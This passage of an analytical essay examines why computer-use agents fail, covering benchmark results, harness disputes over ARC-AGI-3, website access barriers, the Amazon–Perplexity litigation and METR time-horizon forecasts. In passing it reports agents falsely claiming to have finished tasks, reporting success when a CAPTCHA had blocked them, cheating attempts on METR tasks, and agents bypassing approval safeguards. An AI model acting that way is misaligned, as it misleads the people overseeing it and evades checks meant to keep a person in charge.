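The 11.1% is almost certainly one task out of nine. The published percentages for easy, medium and hard tasks fit a total of 108 tasks only if nine were easy for people. Of those nine, one was easy for the agents, four were medium and four were hard.

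The standard for "easy for agents" was also demanding because it used the average score of five models. These apparently included MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, which averaged about 22% on the whole benchmark. If three strong models scored 90% on a task and two weak ones scored 30%, the average would be 66%, and the task wouldn't count as easy. A task can also take people 25 minutes and still be easy to get wrong.

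Newer agents would probably find many more of the tasks easy. GPT-6 Astra averaged 75.0% on the 52 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that Aggarwal and colleagues selected, which is above the 70% line. The result still gives some reason to doubt that human completion time alone can predict an agent's success, which matters for forecasts based on task length.

### What went wrong in the longer tasks?

The designers read the failed attempts and found that agents lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed instead of asking the user and didn't check their results. They concluded that basic control of the screen was not the main problem.

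The purchase-order task shows how an agent can fail to act on a message it has apparently seen. While the agent is filling in the form, the manager makes an exception for a camera, then raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved vendor. The notifications appear in the agent's own screenshots, so the screenshot loop isn't hiding them. The agent treats them as background noise and keeps following the old rules. Agents also spent little effort correcting themselves, with recovering from mistakes and repairing them making up less than 7% of every model's activity.

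Good judgement in such tasks depends little on clicking. In one successful example, an agent filled in nine questionnaires for a student's visa application and noticed that the student had $12,000 in the bank but the programme cost $18,000, so it stopped and asked. When the simulated user supplied a new bank certificate, the agent pointed out that the account number and dates were the same as before and that the file looked suspicious. Weaker agents submitted incomplete applications without asking for the missing evidence.

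The conclusion comes from reading the attempts without counting what caused each failure, so it doesn't show exactly how many failures were of this kind. It also fits some agents better than others. The paper labels 46% of Claude Opus 4.7's tasks as involving trouble with reading or locating things.

Some tasks are mainly about seeing. One user who is afraid of spiders wanted every spider in a gameplay video covered with black. The agent chose a suitable program and kept the video the right length, but at one point it covered the right side of the picture while the spider was on the left. It earned 69% of the credit. Finding the spiders was the job, so it would make no sense to treat that as interface friction and give the agent their positions.

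### How fast are agents?

Agents were very slow in 2025. According to *OSWorld-Human*, one took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person with basic computer experience less than 30 seconds. The study also reports that leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary, based on steps that two computer science students worked out and tested. The higher figure counts several actions, such as clicking on a box, typing and pressing Enter, as one step if a single look at the screen is enough for all of them.

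The 2.7 and 4.3 are the best agent's success rate divided by its two efficiency scores, not direct counts of extra steps. The agent's success rate was 41.4%. To score its efficiency, the researchers weighted each success by the necessary steps divided by the steps the agent took, and averaged over all tasks. They then lowered the result according to how much of its step limit the agent had used on failed tasks. This gave a score of 15.6%, or 9.6% with grouped actions.

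The ratios therefore combine slow successes with long failures. If the failed attempts used 40% of the step limit on average, the penalty would multiply the score by 0.6, and the successful attempts would have taken only about 1.6 times the necessary steps. People don't follow the shortest route either, so the agents' disadvantage compared with real users would be even smaller.

Taking screenshots and carrying out actions used only about 1% of GTA1's time and 3% of Agent S2's. Most of the rest went on the language model's planning and checking. For a person, pointing and clicking take about half of a simple mouse step, by standard operator times. Faster pointing and clicking would therefore speed up a person much more than it would have sped up these agents.

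Aggarwal and colleagues measured newer agents on identical virtual machines, using 50 OSWorld tasks chosen so that agents' scores and rankings would closely match those on a larger set of 295. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% and took 89.5 seconds per task, averaged over five runs. OSWorld's student testers had a median time of 112 seconds on the full benchmark. These figures cover different sets of tasks, and Astra's is a mean while the testers' is a median. A few long tasks raise a mean more than a median, so comparing means would probably favour Astra further. The fastest agents seem to have caught up with newcomers on short tasks.

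On the 52 longer tasks from OSWorld 2.0, Astra at high effort took about 15 minutes on average. The median estimate for a skilled person on the full benchmark is 1.6 hours. But Astra's partial score was 75.0%, so someone would still have to finish or correct a good deal of the work, which could use up much of the time saved.

Speed also depends on judgement. Raising Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its score from 33.6% to 57.6% and cut its average time from 492 to 268 seconds, because the model made fewer useless attempts. At low effort, for instance, it lost time by choosing a poor method, repeatedly trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations instead of typing it.

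### Why faster input and output didn't help

The usual tools for computer-use agents take two to three seconds to carry out an action and return the next screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that takes 2 to 28 milliseconds. With GPT-6 Astra, this cut the computer's time per task from 12.7 seconds to 0.3. But the total time rose from 89.5 seconds to 99.0, so the agent's time, including any waits it requested, must have grown by about 22 seconds.

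The screenshots were arriving before the software had responded. After Astra opened a "Save As" window, the next screenshot didn't show it. Astra requested another, and 5.8 seconds later it received one with the window open. The old delay had given the software time to respond.

A wait of about a tenth of a second would have solved the problem, but the researchers suggest that current models don't use such short waits well because nobody has trained them on computers that respond at different speeds. Removing friction therefore exposed something the agent hadn't learned to do. A person who watches the screen continuously would simply have seen the window open sooner.

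Sending several actions at once saved time more effectively. Limiting Astra to one action per response at very high reasoning effort raised its average time from 127 to 183 seconds, while its score stayed at 91.6%.

### Human limits in computer games

Game researchers faced the opposite problem several years earlier, because their programs could act faster than people. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II by ten games to none. AlphaStar could observe the whole visible part of the map at once, while its opponents had to move a camera. On average it made fewer actions per minute than they did, but in battles it could issue bursts of precise commands that no person could match. A version that had to move the camera then lost a live game to one of the same professionals, though that version had trained for only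 a week.

DeepMind kept the camera in the version it published later that year and limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds. AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8% of the game's ranked players. This is much better evidence of strategic skill than the ten wins, though still imperfect because the cap limited how often AlphaStar could act but not how precisely.

OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, originally reacted in 80 milliseconds. In 2018 OpenAI lengthened this to 200, closer to a person's reaction time, and saw no change in how well it played. The longer delay made the comparison with people fairer, and the result suggested that quick reactions weren't the main reason for the program's strength. The program still received the state of the game as numbers, while people had to read it from the screen.

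*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists six ways in which a contest between a person and a machine can be unfair. The two sides may differ in what they perceive, how they act, how long they have practised, what they know about the game, how much computing power they have and how much common sense they bring. Adding a reaction delay to the machine addresses only some of these differences. Each AlphaStar agent in the January games had practised for up to 200 years of playing time, which no professional player could match. Canaan and colleagues doubt that a contest could be completely fair unless the machine were practically a human being.

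### The harness dispute over ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games in which the player isn't told the rules or the goal. The games are turn-based, so reaction time doesn't matter. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people who were also new to the game. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human baseline on a level gets 1% for that level.

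The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, gives people the same actions as the models, and people use buttons and a keyboard to take them. But people see a coloured picture, while a model receives a 64 by 64 grid of colour codes (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping that reasoning between moves and letting the model summarise older material instead of losing it. With these changes, the score rose to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

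The rise from 7.8% to 38.3% probably compares scores on different games. Zeng and colleagues give Sol's official score as 7.8% on ARC Prize's semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. The 38.3% figure is roughly triple the public score but almost five times the semi-private one.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, weren't acceptable. He did accept general settings that were available to every customer. ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses separately. The standard harness is the same for every provider and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter uses the company's own features for preserving reasoning and shortening long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results from September 2026:

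| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The adapter added 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and 60 at medium effort, so its benefit depended strongly on reasoning effort. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning switched off. At that setting, there was presumably little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit probably came from a fuller record of earlier moves.

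Constantin also points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used different harnesses. With both models in the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%. According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

Newer models haven't closed the gap between the harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives results from December in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard harness, 81.2%.

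The standard harness is better suited to comparing models with each other than with people. People remember why they made their last move without writing it down, so in this respect the adapter's conditions are closer to theirs. But the adapter may also preserve a more exact record than a person could remember. An experimenter could reduce that difference by showing people a list of their earlier moves.

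### When are human-like limits justified?

A limit makes sense when an agent could otherwise succeed without the ability the test is meant to measure. StarCraft is supposed to test strategy, but a player with superhuman control of its units can win with a mediocre plan. DeepMind therefore had good reason to cap AlphaStar's actions.

There is no such reason to slow down an agent that fills in spreadsheets for an employer. Evaluators can report its speed and cost next to its success rate.

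Some interface difficulties are part of the job. If a booking site shows moving advertisements, an agent that will work on that site has to cope with them, so freezing them would make the test too easy. Freezing them is appropriate when the researcher only wants to know whether the agent understood the booking.

The hardest limits to defend in a comparison with people are those that take away something people are allowed to keep. Discarding a model's reasoning after every move is one example. Taking only one picture every 15 seconds is arguably another, although that limit comes from the agent's own design. If researchers disagree about whether a limit is fair, they can run the agent with and without it, as OpenAI did with reaction time. The disagreement matters much less if the score hardly changes.

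## How much do permissions and access decide?

An agent that sees, clicks and plans well still can't finish a task if a website blocks it or it doesn't have the account it needs. Most benchmarks don't reveal this problem because their designers supply the necessary access in advance. On the live web and in workplaces, a lack of access can stop an agent before it has a chance to use its skills.

### Four barriers

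Many websites try to keep out automated visitors. Some show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, and others run scripts that look for signs of an automated browser. An office worker using an ordinary browser gets through, occasionally after spending a few seconds on a puzzle. An agent's browser may look automated, and an agent that solves the puzzle is passing itself off as a person. *AgentHeal* (2026), a benchmark of access problems, treats such puzzles as a point where a person should step in and the agent should not proceed without authorisation.

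It is hard to tell how often this technical blocking stops an agent. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) cites a survey of 50,000 popular websites in which 29% loaded scripts that look for automated browsers, but notes that a site with such a script doesn't necessarily block anyone. Agents also sometimes stop themselves. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Anthropic's browser agent refused to solve one type of CAPTCHA in 20 separate attempts. The researchers recorded these attempts as blocked, but the refusals don't show that the agent was unable to solve the puzzle.

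Identity checks are easy for employees because the job comes with a username, a phone that receives security codes and perhaps a company card. An agent usually has to borrow these from a person. Meta says its assistant Muse can use the login details people share with it without seeing them. That may solve the password problem, but the security code still goes to a person's phone.

Organisations also limit what each person may do once they have logged in. A new employee gets a role, learns who approves what, and can ask a manager for more permissions. An agent often has no role of its own, so it either uses an employee's role or waits for someone to create one. In the survey *Work Agents* (2026), Xu, Du and colleagues include permissions in the definition of a task, alongside its goal and constraints. They also point out that some work an agent delivers isn't finished until other people approve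 it. An expense claim is one example.

Laws and terms of service are the remaining barrier. A website's terms generally assume that a person is using the site. Employees seldom read them, and the employer takes on much of the legal risk. Nobody has settled who is responsible when an agent uses the site instead. Some legal restrictions, such as a block on visitors from a particular country, apply to people and agents alike.

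### How benchmarks remove the barriers

OSWorld 2.0 removes nearly all of these obstacles. It uses self-hosted versions of 31 websites, partly because live sites block bots, and sets up each task with accounts and records for an invented user. On the original OSWorld, the eight Google Drive tasks that most evaluations leave out make little difference to the total score. An agent that passed 86% of the other 361 tasks and failed all eight would score about 84%.

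Even benchmarks on live websites avoid some barriers. WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 sites, was meant to exclude sites that show CAPTCHAs. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham et al., 2026) found that this is increasingly difficult to guarantee. It also found that an agent that fails on the intended site can often get the answer from another one. That hardly matters for a lasagne recipe, but an employee who needs an invoice from a supplier's portal can't get it anywhere else. In the paper's revised benchmark, each task names the site, and a task counts as failed unless the agent completes it there.

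Removing access barriers helps make a test repeatable, because a live site may block one run and admit the next, or change its layout between them. A comparison of skill also requires equal access. But the resulting score only describes how an agent performs once someone has given it access.

### What happens on live websites?

*Web Bench* is the broadest of these tests on live websites. Skyvern, which sells a browser agent, built it with another company, Halluminate. It has 5,750 tasks on 452 sites, chosen from the thousand with the most traffic after the developers removed duplicates, sites without an English version and sites behind paywalls. They published 2,454 of the tasks. According to Steel's *Web navigation benchmark*, 64.4% of the published tasks involve only reading. The rest involve creating (20.9%), updating (7.1%) or deleting (6.1%) content, or handling files (1.5%).

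Agents did much worse at tasks that changed data than at tasks that only read it. Collab365's *New benchmark shows web agents still fail* reports success rates above 70% for reading and 46.6% for writing, with 66% overall for the best fully automated agent. These are 2025 agents, so the rates are out of date, but the gap between reading and writing is still useful because tasks that change data are also the most likely to require a login.

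Access doesn't explain the whole drop, though. Skyvern separates mistakes by the agent from failures of what it calls infrastructure, which include blocked sites, unsolved CAPTCHAs and rejected logins. Its write-up gives no percentage for either group, but the two main causes of failure it names on writing tasks are both mistakes by the agent: claiming to have finished when it hadn't, and not finding the right thing to click. Skyvern still concludes that infrastructure is as important as the agent. Its own browser infrastructure was part of the test, so it has a commercial reason to favour that conclusion.

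The two groups also overlap. Some agents clicked "Submit" and reported success when the site had responded with a CAPTCHA. The form might have gone through without the CAPTCHA, but a more careful agent would have noticed the problem and could have asked for help. Such a failure can reasonably be counted in either group, and the choice changes the share of failures attributed to access.

A speaker at the AI Engineer (2025) conference reported that autonomous agents' scores fell by about 50% or more from reading to writing, while the score of OpenAI's Operator, working under human supervision, fell by only about 10%. The speaker didn't make clear whether these were percentages or percentage points. Operator's smaller drop fits the idea that access caused much of the other agents' decline, because a supervisor can log in or solve a CAPTCHA. But a supervisor can also correct mistakes, and Operator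 was a different agent from the others. A fairer test would run Operator with and without a person whose only job was to get it past access checks.

Researchers who don't sell agents have found the same kind of obstacle. In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania had agents compete on tasks that users submitted. They found that CAPTCHAs were one of three consistent sources of failure on the open web. Another was closing pop-up banners, which looks more like a problem of seeing and clicking than of access.

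The 2026 figures from Akkil and colleagues are more precise but don't isolate the effect of access either. Operator succeeded on 68.6% of their tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported for WebVoyager. The new benchmark replaced easy questions and required agents to stay on the named site, so the 18-point difference has several possible causes. Most of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which has built its own web agent. Success rates ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. With 35 tasks per site, the Booking.com figure has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so the difference between the sites is real, but awkward date pickers could explain it as well as bot detection could.

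Some access failures never appear in the records. A web server normally sends the code "200 OK" when a request succeeds, but the page it returns may be a request for cookie consent or a product list that contains only the word "Loading". *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) points out that analyses based on these codes count such pages as successes. If an agent then gives a wrong answer, a reviewer might blame its reasoning, even though the agent never received the information.

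An experimenter could measure the effect of access properly if a few websites cooperated. The same agent would do the same tasks once as an ordinary visitor and once with the site's permission and a working account. The difference between the two scores would be the effect of access on those sites.

### Amazon and Perplexity

A dispute over online shopping shows how unsettled the legal barrier is. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for users. In October 2025 Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop, and complained that it refused to operate transparently (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued a few days later, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a person.

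In March 2026 a district judge sided with Amazon and barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the judge relied on an earlier case about a company that kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Under this reasoning, a customer's permission isn't enough to let an agent use a website that has refused it access. An appeals court suspended the order within days, before it took effect.

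The appeals court then cancelled the order on 4 August. Much depended on how Comet works, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon directly. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers.

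The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not establishing a new legal regime for agents. They considered only the meaning of "access" in two computer crime laws, on the facts before them. The outcome might well differ for an agent that visits websites from its developer's servers. The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog where McCarthy's analysis appeared, asks where this leaves users, who might now face claims themselves.

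On 10 September, Amazon lost another attempt to restore the ban. On 21 September, it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law instead of hacking law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Shoppers saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

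So a favourable ruling on hacking law doesn't give an agent access to a shop's website. Muse may be able to buy a pushchair, and its user may have every right to do so, but a test on Amazon that week would have recorded a failure.

### Agents that identify themselves

One of Amazon's objections is that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. A shop can't set different rules for agents if it can't tell them from customers. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for identifying agents. The agent signs its requests with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key to learn who operates the agent.

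A signature identifies an agent but doesn't give it permission to use a website. The site can use the signature to admit the agent or to turn it away. On a site that rejects agents, an agent that identifies itself will score lower than an equally skilled one that doesn't. A benchmark on live websites could therefore reward developers for hiding that their agents are agents, and readers might mistake the higher scores for better reasoning.

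Sites have their own incentives to refuse access. Cloudflare, which handles over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that OpenAI's crawler fetched about 1,700 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, compared with about 14 for Google's search crawler. These figures are weak evidence about how sites will treat agents, because crawlers collect pages in bulk while a shopping agent brings a customer. But a shop may still lose something when an agent visits in the customer's place. Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to protect its advertising and upselling, and Amazon complains that agents bypass its personalised recommendations.

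A site can also offer agents an official route, such as an API or a set of MCP tools. Agents then have permission to use the functions the site includes. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. But an official route also lets the site control the agent's command coverage, and coverage was the weakness of ServiceNow's ready-made tools.

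### Does going round the interface count as skill?

Agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the audited OSWorld 2.0 runs. Doing so takes technical ability and isn't always objectionable. If a user only wants a correct spreadsheet, producing it more directly is no worse than using a script to fill blank cells.

When the visible interface contains a safeguard, an agent that bypasses it shouldn't be treated as having done the task properly, even if the result is correct. An accountant who altered a ledger directly to avoid an approval form would show some knowledge of databases, but the employer wouldn't regard the payment as properly made. A verifier that checks only the final balance can't detect whether the approval step was skipped.

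OSWorld 2.0 checks for ways to earn credit without satisfying the user's request, and it reports on the safety of agents' behavior separately from the main score. This separation makes sense for measuring ability, but a reader who sees only the main score may overestimate how much of the work an employer would accept. It would help to publish a second success rate that counts only runs in which the agent stayed within its permissions. Otherwise, an agent that stops at a CAPTCHA or asks for approval gets the same zero as one that couldn't do the task.

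### Is access a kind of friction?

We can reasonably treat access as friction, because giving an agent a working login can raise its score without any change to the model, just as a better menu can. Many barriers also stop agents by accident. For example, a shop may have installed its CAPTCHA to stop spam, and it gains nothing by turning away a customer's agent. It would also be unfair to compare a longtime employee with an agent that has no account, since even a highly skilled human contractor would fail without one.

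Some barriers exist to keep a responsible person in charge. A second login factor is supposed to show that the account holder is present. Requiring a manager to approve large payments is supposed to make someone consider whether each payment is right. If an experimenter removes a required approval to measure friction, the agent is no longer doing the same job, so the approval doesn't count as interface friction.

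This is why it is best to report access separately from friction and skill. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks when it has access, but has access to only 60% of them. If the tasks it can access are as hard as the rest, it completes 48% overall. An employee who succeeds on 75% and has access to 98% completes about 74%. The agent is five percentage points ahead in skill but about 26 points behind in completed tasks. These numbers are invented, but a real comparison could go the same way, and a better model would do little to change the result.

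Access can also be partial. An agent might prepare a payment correctly, then stop because the rules require a manager's approval, which takes twenty seconds. It is better to record this as a completed handover, along with the time the manager spent on it. Recording a failure would penalize the agent for following the rules, and recording an unaided success would leave out the manager's work.

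## What does the split imply for forecasts of real-world autonomy?

Forecasts of how soon agents will do office work unaided often extend a trend in METR's time horizon, which rates tasks by how long they take people. Interface friction complicates these forecasts because a better interface might suddenly improve an agent held back by a poor one, while correcting poor judgement requires a better model.

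### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 software and research tasks, which ranged from one-second choices to projects of many hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them and ran each agent about eight times per task. They then fitted a curve that relates an agent's chance of success, *p*, to the time the task takes a person, *t*:

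log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, because a task with *t* equal to *h* makes the right side zero and *p* one half. The slope β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It averaged about 0.6 on these tasks, so doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. An agent with a horizon of 100 minutes would succeed on about 65% of 50-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 20 minutes.

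A time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can run or how long it takes to finish a task. It also hides how much an agent's success rate varies among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

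Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks and estimated that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or a little over four months.

### The latest horizons

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model succeeded on most of the tasks and few of them were very long. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours on that task set unreliable.

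Scoring rules can matter even more than the number of tasks. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's result for the model was 11.3 hours if attempts METR classified as cheating count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

On 20 November, METR published a new estimate using longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

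The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

### How far behind was computer use?

All these horizons are for software and research tasks, which agents mostly do with code. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to other kinds of work. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were between 50 and 200 minutes. Horizons for computer use, on OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter, or roughly one to three minutes relative to a 100-minute horizon.

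A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use was 21 to 27 months behind the leading horizons, which agrees with METR's description of about two years. Those leading horizons date from March 2025, so computer-use agents should reach a 100-minute horizon between December 2026 and June 2027.

METR called the OSWorld estimate uncertain. It had only overall scores for that benchmark, so it couldn't measure the slope and assumed the software value of 0.6. The agents on the leaderboard also used different harnesses. The OSWorld human times came from people new to the programs, while the software times came from professionals. Experienced office workers would finish the tasks faster, so their times would make the agents' horizons look even shorter.

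The choice of people to compare an agent with can matter a great deal. When Kwa and colleagues tested a few repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Familiarity alone therefore accounted for 2.3 to 4.2 doublings in human completion time, with no change to the agent.

### Did computer use catch up?

OSWorld can't show whether computer-use horizons have reached 100 minutes, because few of its tasks take nearly that long. OSWorld 2.0 is more useful because its tasks have a median estimated time of 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 5 fully completed 31.4% of them, which corresponds to a horizon of about 40 minutes if the slope is again 0.6 and every task is treated as having the median length. On the same assumptions, Claude Fable 5.1's 41.7% corresponds to about 65 minutes, although Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading.

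By this rough calculation, computer use is close to the schedule that the July 2025 study implied. But software horizons grew just as quickly. A 40-hour working week is 37 times 65 minutes and about 60 times 40 minutes, so the gap is about as large as it was in 2025. Computer-use agents are still about two years behind software agents.

The exact ratio doesn't deserve much weight because both the working week and the 1.6 hours depend partly on estimated human times. OSWorld 2.0's strict scoring may also be harsher than METR's pass marks.

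METR suggested poor tooling as one explanation for the original gap, citing the inaccurate clicks of early OSWorld agents. It also noted that agents did badly on WebArena even though they could read the page's code, which weakens this explanation.

The oracle test by Zheng and colleagues allows a rough check. With a slope of 0.6, its rise from 37.8% to 51.1% corresponds to about 0.9 doublings, a small part of a gap of five or six. Agents have also become much better at clicking since then, so the gap should have shrunk noticeably if poor clicking had been the main cause. Other tooling problems, such as slow screenshots or missing commands, could still contribute.

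### What is a better interface worth in months?

The same conversion works for any change of interface. In the matched test of screens and commands, repairing the commands raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 48.2% to 69.3%:

- In log-odds, the rise is 0.81 − (−0.07), or about 0.89.
- Dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives about 1.5 doublings.
- At four to seven months per doubling, that is 6 to 10 months of progress.

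This is only an illustration. It assumes that the slope for software tasks also holds for desktop tasks, for which nobody measured human completion times, and it treats the tasks as if they were all about the same length. The 69.3% figure is also an upper bound.

The assumption about the slope is the weakest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty hardly changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

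Many desktop tasks probably fall in that flat range. If the slope there were 0.3, the same rise in score from the repaired commands would equal 3 doublings, or 12 to 21 months. The flat range would also affect the estimate of how far behind computer use was, because a horizon of one to three minutes has to pass through it. Agents might cross it much faster than the usual doubling rate suggests. Nguyen and Fithian studied only software tasks, so the flat range may be somewhere else for computer use or not exist.

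How much an interface helps also depends on the model. On the business tasks that Bechard and colleagues tested, moving from the browser to the terminal added about 1.6 doublings to Gemma 4 31B's horizon and almost nothing to Claude Sonnet 4.6's. A forecaster who measured the gain on Gemma, the smaller model, and added it to Sonnet's horizon would be wrong by half a year or more.

### Three ways for agents to get past the obstacles

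Developers can remove friction by building better interfaces one program at a time, and each program's gain comes all at once when the new version is released. Popular programs will probably get good commands soon because many customers want them, but an old payroll system with forty users may never get any.

Better models can overcome friction without any change to the software. Each new model brings these gains to every program, including a payroll system. The gains are easier to forecast than new interfaces because they follow a fairly regular trend, but benchmark results often combine the effects of better models and better interfaces. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra together with a faster version of its Codex harness, and reports that tasks on the web benchmark Mind2Web took a little over half as long as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure doesn't show how much of the time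 saved came from the model and how much from the harness.

Access depends on decisions by employers, website owners, courts and other institutions, so there is no reason to expect it to double every four months, or even to move in one direction. Amazon, for example, reduced access when it blocked Meta's assistant.

These different speeds can produce both delays and jumps. Suppose an agent's success rate on the tasks it is allowed to do rises from 40% to 90% in a year, while its employer lets it do only 10% of all tasks. The share of all tasks it completes rises from 4% to 9%. If the employer then raises that limit to 70%, and the added tasks are no harder, the share jumps to 63% with no change to the model. A forecast that extended the first year's trend would have missed this jump, while one based only on the success rate would have been far too high during the first year.

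The three also influence one another. An employer is more likely to grant permissions to an agent that rarely makes mistakes, and a strong model can build interfaces for weaker ones, as Claude Opus 4.8 did for Wu and colleagues. So a delay in one may be shorter than a separate forecast would suggest.

### The unhobbling argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for expecting large gains from removing such obstacles in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that language models have abilities they can't use when run in the usual way, much as a person would do badly in mathematics if they had to answer every question instantly. He called removing these limits "unhobbling". His examples included letting models reason step by step, giving them tools and letting them use a computer.

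Aschenbrenner expected this to lead to an agent that could join a company like a remote employee. Companies would have to change how they work to use earlier systems, but not to use an agent that worked with the same software as everyone else. They might therefore adopt the agent before they had finished adapting to the earlier systems, and the economic effect could come as a jump.

Some harness changes have had effects as large as this argument requires. When Claude Opus 4.5 moved to Claude Code, its CORE-Bench score rose from 42% to 78%, which equals about 2.6 doublings at a slope of 0.6. Agents also learned to use ordinary desktop software roughly as fast as Aschenbrenner's argument required.

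Much of what an agent lacks at work may be context. Epoch AI asked in 2025 why nobody had automated email, although a model can write one in seconds. It answered that the model lacks information such as whether the recipient wants the job on offer, or what two people agreed last week. Giving the model a calendar is easy, but giving it people's conversations would mean recording them, which raises privacy and security problems. A new employee also lacks this context, but picks it up by being around when people talk.

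Aschenbrenner could answer that missing context is one more hobble, and his list of hobbles did include long memory. But if every obstacle counts as a hobble, the argument no longer helps predict when agents will get past them, because some need only a software update and others require people to change how they run meetings.

Forecasters also risk counting the same progress twice. Kwa and colleagues attribute part of the growth in horizons to better use of tools and better recovery from mistakes, and METR chooses a suitable harness for each model before it measures the horizon. The trend therefore already includes past gains from unhobbling. Extending the trend and then adding 6 to 10 months for better interfaces is justified only if interfaces are about to improve faster than they have been.

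Removing a limit can also reveal another weakness straight away, as faster screenshots did with GPT-6 Astra.

### How did earlier forecasts turn out?

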